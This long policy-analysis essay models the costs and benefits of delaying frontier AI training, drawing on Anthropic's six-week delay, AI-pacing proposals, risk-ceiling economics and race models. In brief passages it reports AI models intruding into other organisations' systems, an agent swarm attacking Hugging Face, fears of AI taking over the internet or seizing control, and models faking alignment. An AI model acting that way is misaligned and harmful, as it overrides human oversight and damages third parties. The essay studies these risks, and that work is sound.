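The same delay also costs more progress than it once did. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so over that period the length grows by a factor of

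2^(1.38/3.6) ≈ 1.3.

A rival whose best model could complete 20-hour tasks at the start of the delay would reach about 26-hour tasks by the end. Over a full year, task length would grow about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)). METR's tasks mostly involve software, so these figures may not apply to other kinds of work.

METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Ortutay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. At double the pace, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

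Anthropic won't fall behind by the full factor of 1.3, because it hasn't stopped all its research. If its smaller experiments recovered a third of the delay, for example, the net loss would be four weeks. OpenAI also lost roughly 25 days to its two general halts, which would reduce Anthropic's net loss against it to about 17 days even if Anthropic recovered nothing. A rival that never stopped would gain six weeks, less whatever Anthropic recovers.

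Losing the lead would also weaken Anthropic's influence if Amodei is right about how the company improves the industry. He believes it can pull competitors towards safer practices by showing that those practices attract staff and customers, and that this works best when the company is leading. In a footnote, he concedes that it still works to some extent when a company isn't.

### Six weeks of revenue

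Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly that even a short delay could be expensive. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's share prospectus, gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and about $17 billion for the third, an increase of 47%.

To get a rough upper bound, suppose that revenue would have kept growing by 47% every quarter, that all of this growth depends on the next model, and that the delay pushes it back by six weeks. Six weeks is 0.46 of a quarter, so the share of revenue missing from each later quarter would be

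1 − 1/1.47^0.46 ≈ 0.16.

Each later quarter would bring in about 16% less revenue than it otherwise would have. That is about $2.8 billion based on the third quarter's revenue, and the amount would rise as the company grew.

The shortfall depends heavily on the growth rate. Revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters, and at that rate the shortfall would be about 34%. At 20% a quarter, it would be about 8%. The same method can be used to estimate the shortfall for delays of other lengths.

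| Length of wait | Growth in the length of task that frontier models can complete | Upper bound on the revenue missing from each later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.09 times | 6% |
| One month | 1.2 times | 12% |
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 16% |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 32% |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 54% |
| One year | 10 times | 79% |

The revenue figures in the lower rows are especially unrealistic because they are calculated as if Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 47% a quarter, or almost fivefold a year, throughout the wait and beyond.

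Even for a six-week delay, the true loss is probably well below 16%. Anthropic released several new models between September and November, and it can still improve its existing models through post-training and sell them to more customers. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing power than it has ordered, which suggests that it could use some of the capacity reserved for the delayed run to serve customers. Growth will also slow eventually, and being six weeks behind will then mean missing much less revenue.

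The calculation assumes that the delay only postpones Anthropic's growth. The loss could exceed the bound if customers left for good, since a business that rebuilds its software around a competitor's model might not come back. Rojas notes that Anthropic's business customers rely on predictable release schedules to plan their own products. Six weeks seems short enough for most of them to wait, particularly as the company had never announced a launch date, but the risk of losing them would increase if Anthropic extended the delay several times.

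### Bills that continue during the wait

Anthropic has also promised to pay for computing power and infrastructure for years ahead, whether or not it is training a new model. It disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a filing on November 2. Its final prospectus listed $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Huxiu's summary of the October filing lists agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft.

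Most of these bills are for later years, so dividing the total by the number of weeks would overstate the present cost of waiting. Recent spending is a better guide. Anthropic spent about $7.8 billion, or 48% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would spend about $1.8 billion in six weeks, though it has grown since.

Only part of that total could go to waste, because it includes the computers that serve customers, and Anthropic can reassign the capacity set aside for pretraining to other work. The company can easily afford a delay of a few weeks, as it had about $131 billion on hand in October. The commitments matter more for long waits, because Anthropic ordered the capacity expecting its revenue to keep growing quickly.

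### Whether the run would have started in November

All these estimates assume that Anthropic would have started pretraining in November if it hadn't raised its standard. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the announced delay would fall in a natural gap between pretraining runs and might have had little or no effect on Anthropic.

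Anthropic's recent releases fit this suspicion but don't confirm it. The company released new models in September, October and November, so its staff had plenty of other work. But developers can prepare one model for release while pretraining the next, and the release dates don't show when Anthropic had planned to use its largest computing clusters.

Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought that someone inside the company would expose a sham. That is some reassurance against an outright invention, but less against an exaggeration. For example, if Anthropic had a loose plan to start in November and would probably have missed the date for ordinary reasons, it could have described the delay as a safety measure, and employees might honestly disagree about whether that description was false.

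The transfers are better evidence that the company is making a sacrifice, because moving more than 100 specialists away from capabilities work slows that work even if the training run was never going to start in November. The transfers don't show that the run would have been ready.

A dated schedule would come closer to showing whether the delay was real. Anthropic could show the embedded evaluators its training plan from before the decision, the computing power it had reserved for November, and the state of the code and data at that point. If everything was ready and the reserved machines then went to other work, the delay was real. If the data or the machines weren't going to be ready until late December, most of the delay would have happened anyway. The evaluators could publish their conclusion without revealing the model's design.

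Anthropic had disclosed a similar delay a month before Amodei's essay, in the prospectus it filed on October 26. It said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to improve protection against theft of the weights. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that the company did not identify the model or say when the delay took place. The two announcements may describe the same delay, since both concern weight security and six weeks is more than a month, or they may describe separate delays totaling more than ten weeks.

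If Anthropic was describing the same delay in October, it had decided on the delay before the planned start, so it is less likely to have invented it as an excuse for missing the date. It would also have made the claim in a document that investors can sue over if it is materially misleading. The delay could still have been a natural gap planned well in advance.

Anthropic had commercial reasons both to present itself as careful and to avoid alarming its new shareholders. Its shares began trading on November 19, eleven days before Amodei's announcement, after a record offering that raised $81 billion. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

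Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that security-related interruptions could delay revenue and harm its competitive position. When it announced the delay, its shares rose 15.9% in a day, to $106.45. Investors may instead have been reacting to widespread speculation that the company had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Those who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month, and if it was the same one, they learned little new about its cost from the essay.

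## A model of waiting when nobody knows how fast safety research works

Anthropic chose how long its six-week delay would last. A company waiting for a research result can only estimate the probability of different waiting times, and even a simple probability model shows why such a wait is hard to plan for.

### A milestone that may never arrive

Suppose researchers have a 5% chance of reaching a milestone each month, however long they have already been trying. The average wait is 1/0.05 = 20 months. They will need more than a year if they fail twelve times in a row, and the chance of that is

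0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

A company that stopped training would therefore have a 54% chance of still waiting after a year and about a 5% chance after almost five years.

This assumes someone knows the monthly chance. Suppose instead that the milestone is equally likely to be achievable, with a 10% monthly chance of success, or out of reach, with a zero chance. The chance of success in the first month is still 5%, but the average wait is now infinite, because it combines a 10-month average with a wait that never ends.

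Failure now also carries information. If the milestone is achievable, the chance of a year without success is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. If it is out of reach, a year without success is certain. After such a year, the probability that the milestone will never arrive is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28) ≈ 0.78.

After one fruitless year, the probability of "never" rises from 50% to 78%, and the chance of success in the next month falls from 5% to about 2%. After a second fruitless year, the probability of "never" reaches 93%. The outlook gets worse the longer the company waits, unlike in the original example, where a company that had waited a year in vain would still expect to wait another 20 months on average.

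A very small monthly chance of success has much the same effect as a zero chance. If the pessimistic possibility is 0.5% a month, the average wait is (10 + 200)/2 = 105 months. After a year without success, the company should expect to wait about another 156 months.

A time limit makes the average wait finite again. If the company resumes training after 12 months whatever happens, it waits 9.2 months on average when the monthly chance of reaching the milestone is known to be 5%, and 9.6 months when that chance is either 10% or zero. The average waits are now nearly equal, but the chance of reaching the milestone before training resumes is 46% in the first case and 36% in the second. The limit lets the company plan for the delay, but it may have to resume without the safety result.

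Even a partial result in safety research can reduce the danger. An economic model published in November 2026 treats safety research as gradual, and its numbers come from a set of proposals for slowing American AI companies.

### Four ways to slow the leading companies

The AI Futures Project made these proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the non-profit had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The proposals followed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research through international coordination. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the letter, according to the think tank IFP.

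| Option | Example | What auditors would check | When capability research could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That no frontier training takes place | When the government moves to another option |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its computing power | When the government lowers the minimums |
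| Older models for research | Only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | Which models do research | As newer models become old enough |
| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself | Whenever the estimated risk stays below the limit |

The AI Futures Project would begin with the simple pause, which it sees as a stopgap, and work towards the risk limit, using either the minimum shares or the older-models rule in between. Even with a strict pause, companies could generate training data in advance and people could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

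Auditors checking the minimum shares would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and a lot of work is both. Requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research is meant to solve this. Any capability research a company labels as safety research would then also help its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. The project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

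The older-models rule resembles Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors, but it lasts about 20 times as long. It would also delay when a model capable of sabotaging research could influence the next one.

Of the four, only the risk limit makes progress depend directly on evidence of safety. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate a company's future risk, and a company with a strong safety case could continue. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if governments run it well, but warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could abuse their judgement. It also concedes that 1% a month is an enormous risk. For comparison, US aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

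The project gives a worked example to show where such a limit might lie. The example covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people. A risk limit cuts that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month.

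The example also needs a limit on delay. The project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American methods. If US companies halted, China would lose that help and, by the project's estimate, need about a year to catch up.

### How the model works

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model around this example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay when nobody knows safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the risk from later models.

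At full speed, the company in the model devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does with it. Capability research speeds up as computing power grows and as better models help with the work, so the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

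Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The risk in any month is

(h + k × speed of capability growth) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of moving up to a more capable one. Both assume no safety knowledge. Capability stops growing during a pause, which removes the k term, but the existing model remains dangerous. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the risk. Knowledge gained early protects every later model just as well.

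The formula gives a rate rather than a probability. Adding up the rate over all the months gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a rate of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

At what Gan calls the fitted productivity, a month of research at the usual 5% share adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3% of all later risk. A six-week delay would remove about 11%. Extra computing power helps less than one might expect. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the company puts everything into safety, the share rises 20-fold, but learning speeds up only by a factor of

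0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.74.

The regulator promises that the monthly rate will never exceed 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company at that level. At full speed, the company exceeds the risk limit from the fourteenth month on, and the rate reaches 1.20 by the end.

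### The shortest possible wait

Four steps give the minimum time the company needs.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk from use alone would be 2.82 a month, high enough to expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. Research must reduce that risk to 0.0492 a month, a factor of about 57.

A 57-fold reduction requires S to reach ln 57 ≈ 4.05. Since each halving takes 0.69, that is about 5.8 halvings.

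The fastest possible learning, with all computing power in safety research, adds 0.086 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 to S each month. One halving therefore takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least

4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The company has 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. At the fitted productivity, it needs at least 17.2 months, which is well within that limit. If productivity is only a fraction *a* of the fitted value, the minimum becomes 17.2/*a* months, which exceeds 30 when *a* is below 0.57. At half the fitted productivity, the company needs more than 34 months.

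Rearranging the schedule can't avoid this minimum, because the calculation already assumes the fastest possible learning throughout. A regulator who can't rule out a productivity below 0.57 therefore can't guarantee that both promises will be kept. As productivity approaches zero, the required time grows without limit, just as the average wait became infinite once there was some chance that the milestone was unreachable.

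Planning for average productivity also gives too short a wait. If productivity is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.75 times the fitted value, the average is the fitted value, which gives a minimum wait of 17 months. But the minimum would be 69 months at the lower productivity and 10 at the higher, an average of 39.

Meeting the minimum isn't enough, either. The calculation leaves the company no computing power to develop the final model, and it doesn't account for the danger of the training steps that lead to it. The company needs a schedule that allows for both.

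### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes one such schedule, in which the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and holds capability constant. It then develops capability as it would have at full speed, exactly a year late.

This works because computing power grows fourfold during that year. The capability research that originally needed half the company's computing power now needs an eighth, which leaves seven-eighths for safety research while the company works through the original plan.

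Training steps add to the danger, so the company needs one more halving than in the minimum calculation. Under the schedule, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Below 0.57, it can't keep both under any schedule, and between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether it can.

At the fitted productivity of safety research, the schedule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 2%, compared with 75% for full-speed development. If productivity is only 0.69, the chance is 8% under the schedule and slightly above 75% at full speed.

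The downside is that customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan measures their loss as a share of the value they would have received at full speed, with future value discounted by 3% a year. They lose all of that value over two years but only 13% over five. The five-year loss is much smaller because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the value arrives after full service resumes.

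Better evidence about productivity makes cheaper schedules possible.

| Schedule | Productivity it needs | Risk at the fitted productivity | Value lost over two years | Value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to a 5% safety share | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
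| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

The middle schedule exceeds the monthly limit at the fitted productivity, although its total risk is low. The last schedule is the cheapest that stays within the limit, but it has no margin if safety research is slower than expected.

A real company might not survive the first schedule. Even if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would forgo about $170 billion over 30 months, and it had about $131 billion on hand in October. In the model, the company's computing power keeps doubling every six months while no customer pays for it. Without funding from a government or very patient investors, the growth in computing power that makes the replay easy would probably stop.

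Developers can reduce some of the risk without waiting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability research keeps its original dates. If customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, and most of the safety work comes early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is far higher than it would be after a year of learning.

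### Whether to slow down early or late

A company can stay within a monthly risk limit and still build up a large total risk. Gan also simulates a company that works as usual until its risk reaches the limit, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. At the fitted productivity, this company keeps both promises, but its total risk is 64.5%. A company that spends a year learning and then puts all its spare computing power into safety keeps the same promises with a total risk of 2%.

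The difference comes from the first year. Early models are well below the limit, so the limit gives the company no reason to do extra safety research until month 13, when the dangerous part of the climb is close. The AI Futures Project warns of a version of this problem, saying that its own risk limit might not encourage enough long-term alignment research. A regulator could address this by combining the limit with a minimum safety share from the start, or by limiting total risk instead of monthly risk.

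The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree more fundamentally about when extra time is most valuable. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when mistakes are most dangerous and capable AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause helps most at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. At that point the existing model is fairly safe to keep using, and nearly all the danger that new knowledge could prevent still lies ahead.

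Gan tests the case for delaying the pause by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb and that half of the early knowledge loses its value. The best time to pause then moves to just after month 9. Pausing at that point lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, but pausing immediately still lowers it by 44.8, so starting early loses little.

The disagreement depends partly on what a company does with its newest model during a late pause. In Gan's model, the danger from using it continues until research reduces that danger, and by month 16 another month of waiting at the usual safety share does more harm than good. The AI Futures Project expects a company that catches a model misbehaving to withdraw it from use. That would remove much of the danger of waiting, but researchers would also lose the capable assistant that was supposed to make late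 research so productive. A late pause looks best if the company can safely use its newest model for alignment research, but whether it can is one of the questions that research is supposed to answer.

### When safety research achieves little

Under a limit on risk, the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is, whereas a fixed period or a fixed division of computing power lets the risk vary instead. In Gan's simulations, the company that slows down only when it reaches the limit causes a delay of 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that, and 52 months at a quarter.

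Such a long delay can also make a catastrophe more likely. If the company stayed at the limit of 0.0492 for 70 months, the total would be

H = 0.0492 × 70 ≈ 3.4,

which means a 97% chance of catastrophe. In the simulation at a quarter of the fitted productivity, the figure is 95%, well above the 75% that Gan assigns to full speed in that comparison. A regulator who responded to slow research by simply extending the wait could therefore do harm, unless the company also withdrew its dangerous models.

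Gan also examines the extreme case where safety research produces nothing. Minimum shares then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level. Requiring older models for research raises the risk by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end.

A 12-month pause at the beginning still lowers the risk by 4.7 points. Computing power accumulates during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. This result depends on Gan's assumption that moving up to a given level is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes the step more dangerous, the accumulated computing power could cancel out the pause's benefit. The AI Futures Project fears this kind of rush after an international agreement breaks down.

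### Which numbers are judgments

These percentages are based on assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and 40% risks, the three companies and the one-year limit on delay all come from the AI Futures Project. It offered the first four purely as an example and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

Safety productivity is even less certain, because nobody has measured it in units of risk. Gan derives it from the project's estimate that a risk limit would reduce the danger from 75% to 40%. He treats that limit as if it were a 12-month pause at the beginning, with the usual share of safety research and no growth in computing power. A 75% risk corresponds to H = 1.386. A year of research at 0.086 a month cuts this to

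1.386 × e^(−12 × 0.086) ≈ 0.493,

and the danger during the pause adds 0.018. The total, 0.511, corresponds to a 40% risk. The fitted productivity is therefore a guess about regulation, converted into a speed of research. The conversion is loose as well, since the project expects its risk limit to slow companies mainly near the end.

Gan chose several other inputs without direct evidence, including the shares of computing power, the even split of danger between using models and training stronger ones, and the share of danger, three-quarters, that falls in the second half of the climb. The assumption that computing power doubles every six months follows a past trend in the amount used for training, and that trend may not continue.

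If the climb takes 36 months instead of 18, the lowest productivity at which any schedule can keep both promises falls only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50. But customers would lose much more if all spare computing power went into safety after a year of learning. They would lose 43% of their five-year value, compared with 13% for the 18-month climb, because they would receive nothing for four of the five years.

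The assumption that early knowledge keeps its value matters more. If half of that knowledge is lost as models improve, learning before scaling requires a productivity of 1.07, which is above the fitted value. Such a loss is a serious possibility. If the hard alignment problems are still ahead, as Hubinger expects, a company could spend a year learning mostly about models it will soon replace.

Many people also put the danger far below 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5% to 10%. These figures cover different periods and outcomes from the 18-month example, so they are only a rough guide to the risk it should assume.

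Gan reruns the model with lower risks and tightens the monthly limit in proportion. The final model must still become 57 times safer, so the minimum productivity stays at 0.57. A regulator might instead keep the original limit, since whether a 4.9% monthly rate is acceptable doesn't depend on how safe full speed turns out to be. Applying Gan's formula to that case gives much shorter waits.

| Risk at full speed | Monthly limit reduced in proportion | Risk if the company learns first, at 0.69 productivity | Shortest learning time if the limit stays at 4.9% |
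|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.9% | 8% | 17.2 months |
| 25% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 10.5 months |
| 10% | 0.37% | 0.6% | 6.3 months |
| 5% | 0.18% | 0.3% | 3.2 months |

The third column assumes a year of learning, with all spare computing power going to safety afterwards and the tighter limits in force. The benefit shrinks from 67 percentage points to less than 5 as the initial risk falls, while customers lose the same amount of service. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could accept everything in Gan's model and still think the year is not worth the lost service, though 5% would be a very high chance of permanently losing control of AI.

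### A rival that keeps moving

In the model, the company can safely delay for up to 12 months, regardless of what its rival does. In reality, a rival might speed up when it sees a chance to take the lead, slow down for its own safety, or steal the results of the extra research. The company might also overestimate its lead, in which case a schedule that uses all 12 months could fail even if safety research goes as planned.

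A rival can also cause a catastrophe, however careful the leading company is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign competitor that develops at full speed to its model. Slowing the leader at the risk limit still lowers the leader's own risk, from 75% to 65%, but raises the risk to the world from 80% to 97%. This is because the limit slows the leader late, when its models are already very capable, and the competitor catches up with less safety knowledge.

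An early pause does much better in the same model. If the leader stops for 12 months at the start and does safety research, the risk to the world falls from 80% to 29%. This assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from both, for instance by using its advanced AI for defence. Competition within a country also weakens restraint. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one company slowing down achieves much less than a rule that binds every company.

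## The case for and against waiting alone

A developer thinking of pausing alone has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. The argument is convincing against only some solo pauses, depending on who pauses, for how long, and how dangerous the models already are.

### The argument for carrying on

The argument has four premises.

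1. Rivals will continue whatever one company does. Anthropic relied on this in its 2026 policy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen.
2. The rivals' models will be less safe. Anthropic's policy warns that careless developers would set the pace, and Amodei adds that holding back may leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".
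3. The company that stops will lose the revenue and the frontier models that its safety research needs. Anthropic holds this too, and opponents of a pause made the point about frontier models in 2023.
4. The company will lose its influence over laws and over the rest of the industry. This is also part of Anthropic's case, and Amodei's account of how the company improves the industry depends on it.

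If all four are true, a company that stops alone makes a catastrophe more likely, and even a company that fears its own models should keep building them. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a pause that others can ignore mainly hurts those companies.

Industry leaders say they would accept a pause that everyone joined. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

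### How much safer the careful company is

The second premise holds only if the company that stops is meaningfully safer than the company that overtakes it. There is little evidence that this is so. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have intruded into other organisations' systems, and Amodei himself thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure. If the companies are about equally safe, the world loses little when a rival finishes first.

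A separate worry is that authoritarian governments might misuse a model that works exactly as they intend. One American company stopping alone adds little to this risk while other American companies stay ahead of China. The worry applies much more to a stop across the whole US industry.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

In the 2023 forum debate, one opponent of a pause relied mainly on the third premise. The critic argued that researchers seldom get a complex system right the first time, so they need to build it, watch it fail and correct it. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which the critic thought developers could already align fairly well. The critic added that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked mostly on theory, and the critic thought little of it had proved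 useful.

Other participants replied that the failure of the early theories doesn't show that the newer methods work. Training a model to give polite answers might teach it to play a pleasant character without changing what it would do with more power. Some also thought the most serious dangers would appear only in stronger systems. Building such a system is the quickest way to get evidence of those dangers, but also the riskiest.

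The critic's two claims are also in tension. If GPT-4 was already well aligned, researchers had little left to fix in it, but then its good behaviour was weak evidence that their methods would work on a model that was harder to align.

Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have had little value, and compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought extra time would be useful, and called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also thought progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, as AI did more of the work of building its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

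This weakens the third premise considerably. A developer that stops training keeps the models it has, and if there are years of research left to do on those, it doesn't need the next model to continue that work. The Anthropic experiment in which AI agents reduced ten alignment failures used small open models, which any company could study.

But stopping does limit a developer's research. The problems that matter most may appear only in stronger models, and the developer would have no access to the internals of its rivals' unreleased ones. This would matter little after six weeks, when its best model would still be close to the frontier, but after two years at the current pace of progress, its researchers might again be in the position Amodei describes for 2023.

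His argument also leaves open when the best time to stop is. Next year's models will probably teach researchers more than this year's, so a company could always use the same reasoning to justify building another. Some uses of extra time also don't depend on capable models. Amodei says a slower pace would give society more time to debate how to use AI, which was equally true in 2023.

Money is a tighter constraint than research material. A company that stops scaling can keep selling its current models, but customers will gradually leave as rivals release better ones. A pause of several years would probably need outside funding.

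### What a stopped company could still influence

Amodei has described how Anthropic influences other companies through hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this, according to the passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

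A company that stopped for years would probably attract fewer candidates and lose some of this influence. But by Amodei's account, a company can have this influence without leading, so a modest delay need not end it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence while promoting good practices, encourages its rivals to do both.

Anthropic's influence over laws is harder to judge. Lawmakers may listen more to a company at the frontier, but that hasn't been enough to get rules that would make it unnecessary for one company to stop alone.

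### A break-even example

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the six-week delay, reduced the argument to two rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful developer finishes first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

If the careful developer would otherwise certainly finish first, stopping alone costs 20 percentage points. But the stop might also lead to a general slowdown, in which things go well 95% of the time. If *q* is the chance that this happens, the probability of a good outcome after stopping is

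0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*).

This equals the original 80% when

*q* = (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 0.57.

The developer should therefore stop only if it has at least a 57% chance of getting everyone else to stop too. That is a lot to expect from one company's decision, but the threshold is sensitive to every number in the example.

| Change to the example | Chance of causing a general slowdown at which stopping breaks even |
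|---|---|
| No change | 57% |
| Careful developer succeeds 70% of the time | 29% |
| Careful developer succeeds 90% of the time | 86% |
| Rival succeeds 50% of the time | 67% |
| Rival succeeds 70% of the time | 40% |
| General slowdown succeeds 85% of the time | 80% |
| General slowdown succeeds 99% of the time | 51% |
| Careful developer has only a one-in-three chance of finishing first | 19% |

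The assumption in the last row changes the result most. With three evenly matched companies, a careful one that keeps going will probably lose anyway. Its continuing gives a 67% chance of a good outcome, and stopping could lower that by at most 7 percentage points. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so an even race is a more realistic assumption than a certain win.

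The value of a general slowdown is also in dispute. The critic from the 2023 debate put the chance of catastrophe from alignment failure at 1% to 2%, but thought the powers needed to enforce an effective global pause would carry a 30% to 40% risk of tyranny. On those estimates, a general slowdown would turn out well at most 70% of the time, which is worse than carrying on. The prospect of causing one would then not justify stopping alone, however likely it was.

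So far the developer has stopped for good. In a temporary stop, it uses the time to make its own models safer and then rejoins the race. Suppose two companies are level, and a delay cuts the careful one's chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%. If it had continued, things would have gone well 70% of the time. To match that after the delay, its own success rate must rise from 80% to 85%, because

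0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.70.

Even if no rival reacts, a delay is worthwhile if the added safety outweighs the company's reduced chance of winning the race. The company therefore has to estimate how much each week of waiting improves safety and how much it reduces that chance. A short delay to finish specific repairs can be worthwhile by this standard. An open-ended wait for a research result is much less likely to be, because the company keeps losing ground without knowing whether safety will improve at all.

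### Racing when only the winner's safety matters

In the example, the chance of a general slowdown is an assumption. Race models are attempts to predict how rivals would respond, based on what each of them wants.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI causes no disaster equals its safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

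Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin *m*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *m*. The runner-up prefers this to losing when

*s* − *m* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *m*/*e*.

The leader therefore can't be safer than *m*/*e* without being overtaken. If its margin (*m*) is 0.2 and each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), its AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity (*e*) raises that to 40%.

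By the same formula, a company close behind the leader does good by stopping alone, while a leader may do harm, especially if it leaves two close rivals to compete for first place. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, with *e* = 0.5. The leader wins, and is safe 40% of the time. If the runner-up quits, the leader's margin grows to 0.3 and its safety rises to 60%. If the leader quits instead, the other two are only 0.1 apart, and the new leader is safe only 20% of the time.

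Extra teams and greater enmity tend to raise the danger. More surprisingly, information about how capable each team is also tends to raise it, according to *Racing to the precipice*. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, examines whether an agreement to stop would hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so any promise to stop is unstable. The post argues that this is wrong for AI if the risk of doom is high enough. When nobody else is building, a side prefers to stop too if the probability of doom exceeds

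*W* / (*W* + *D*),

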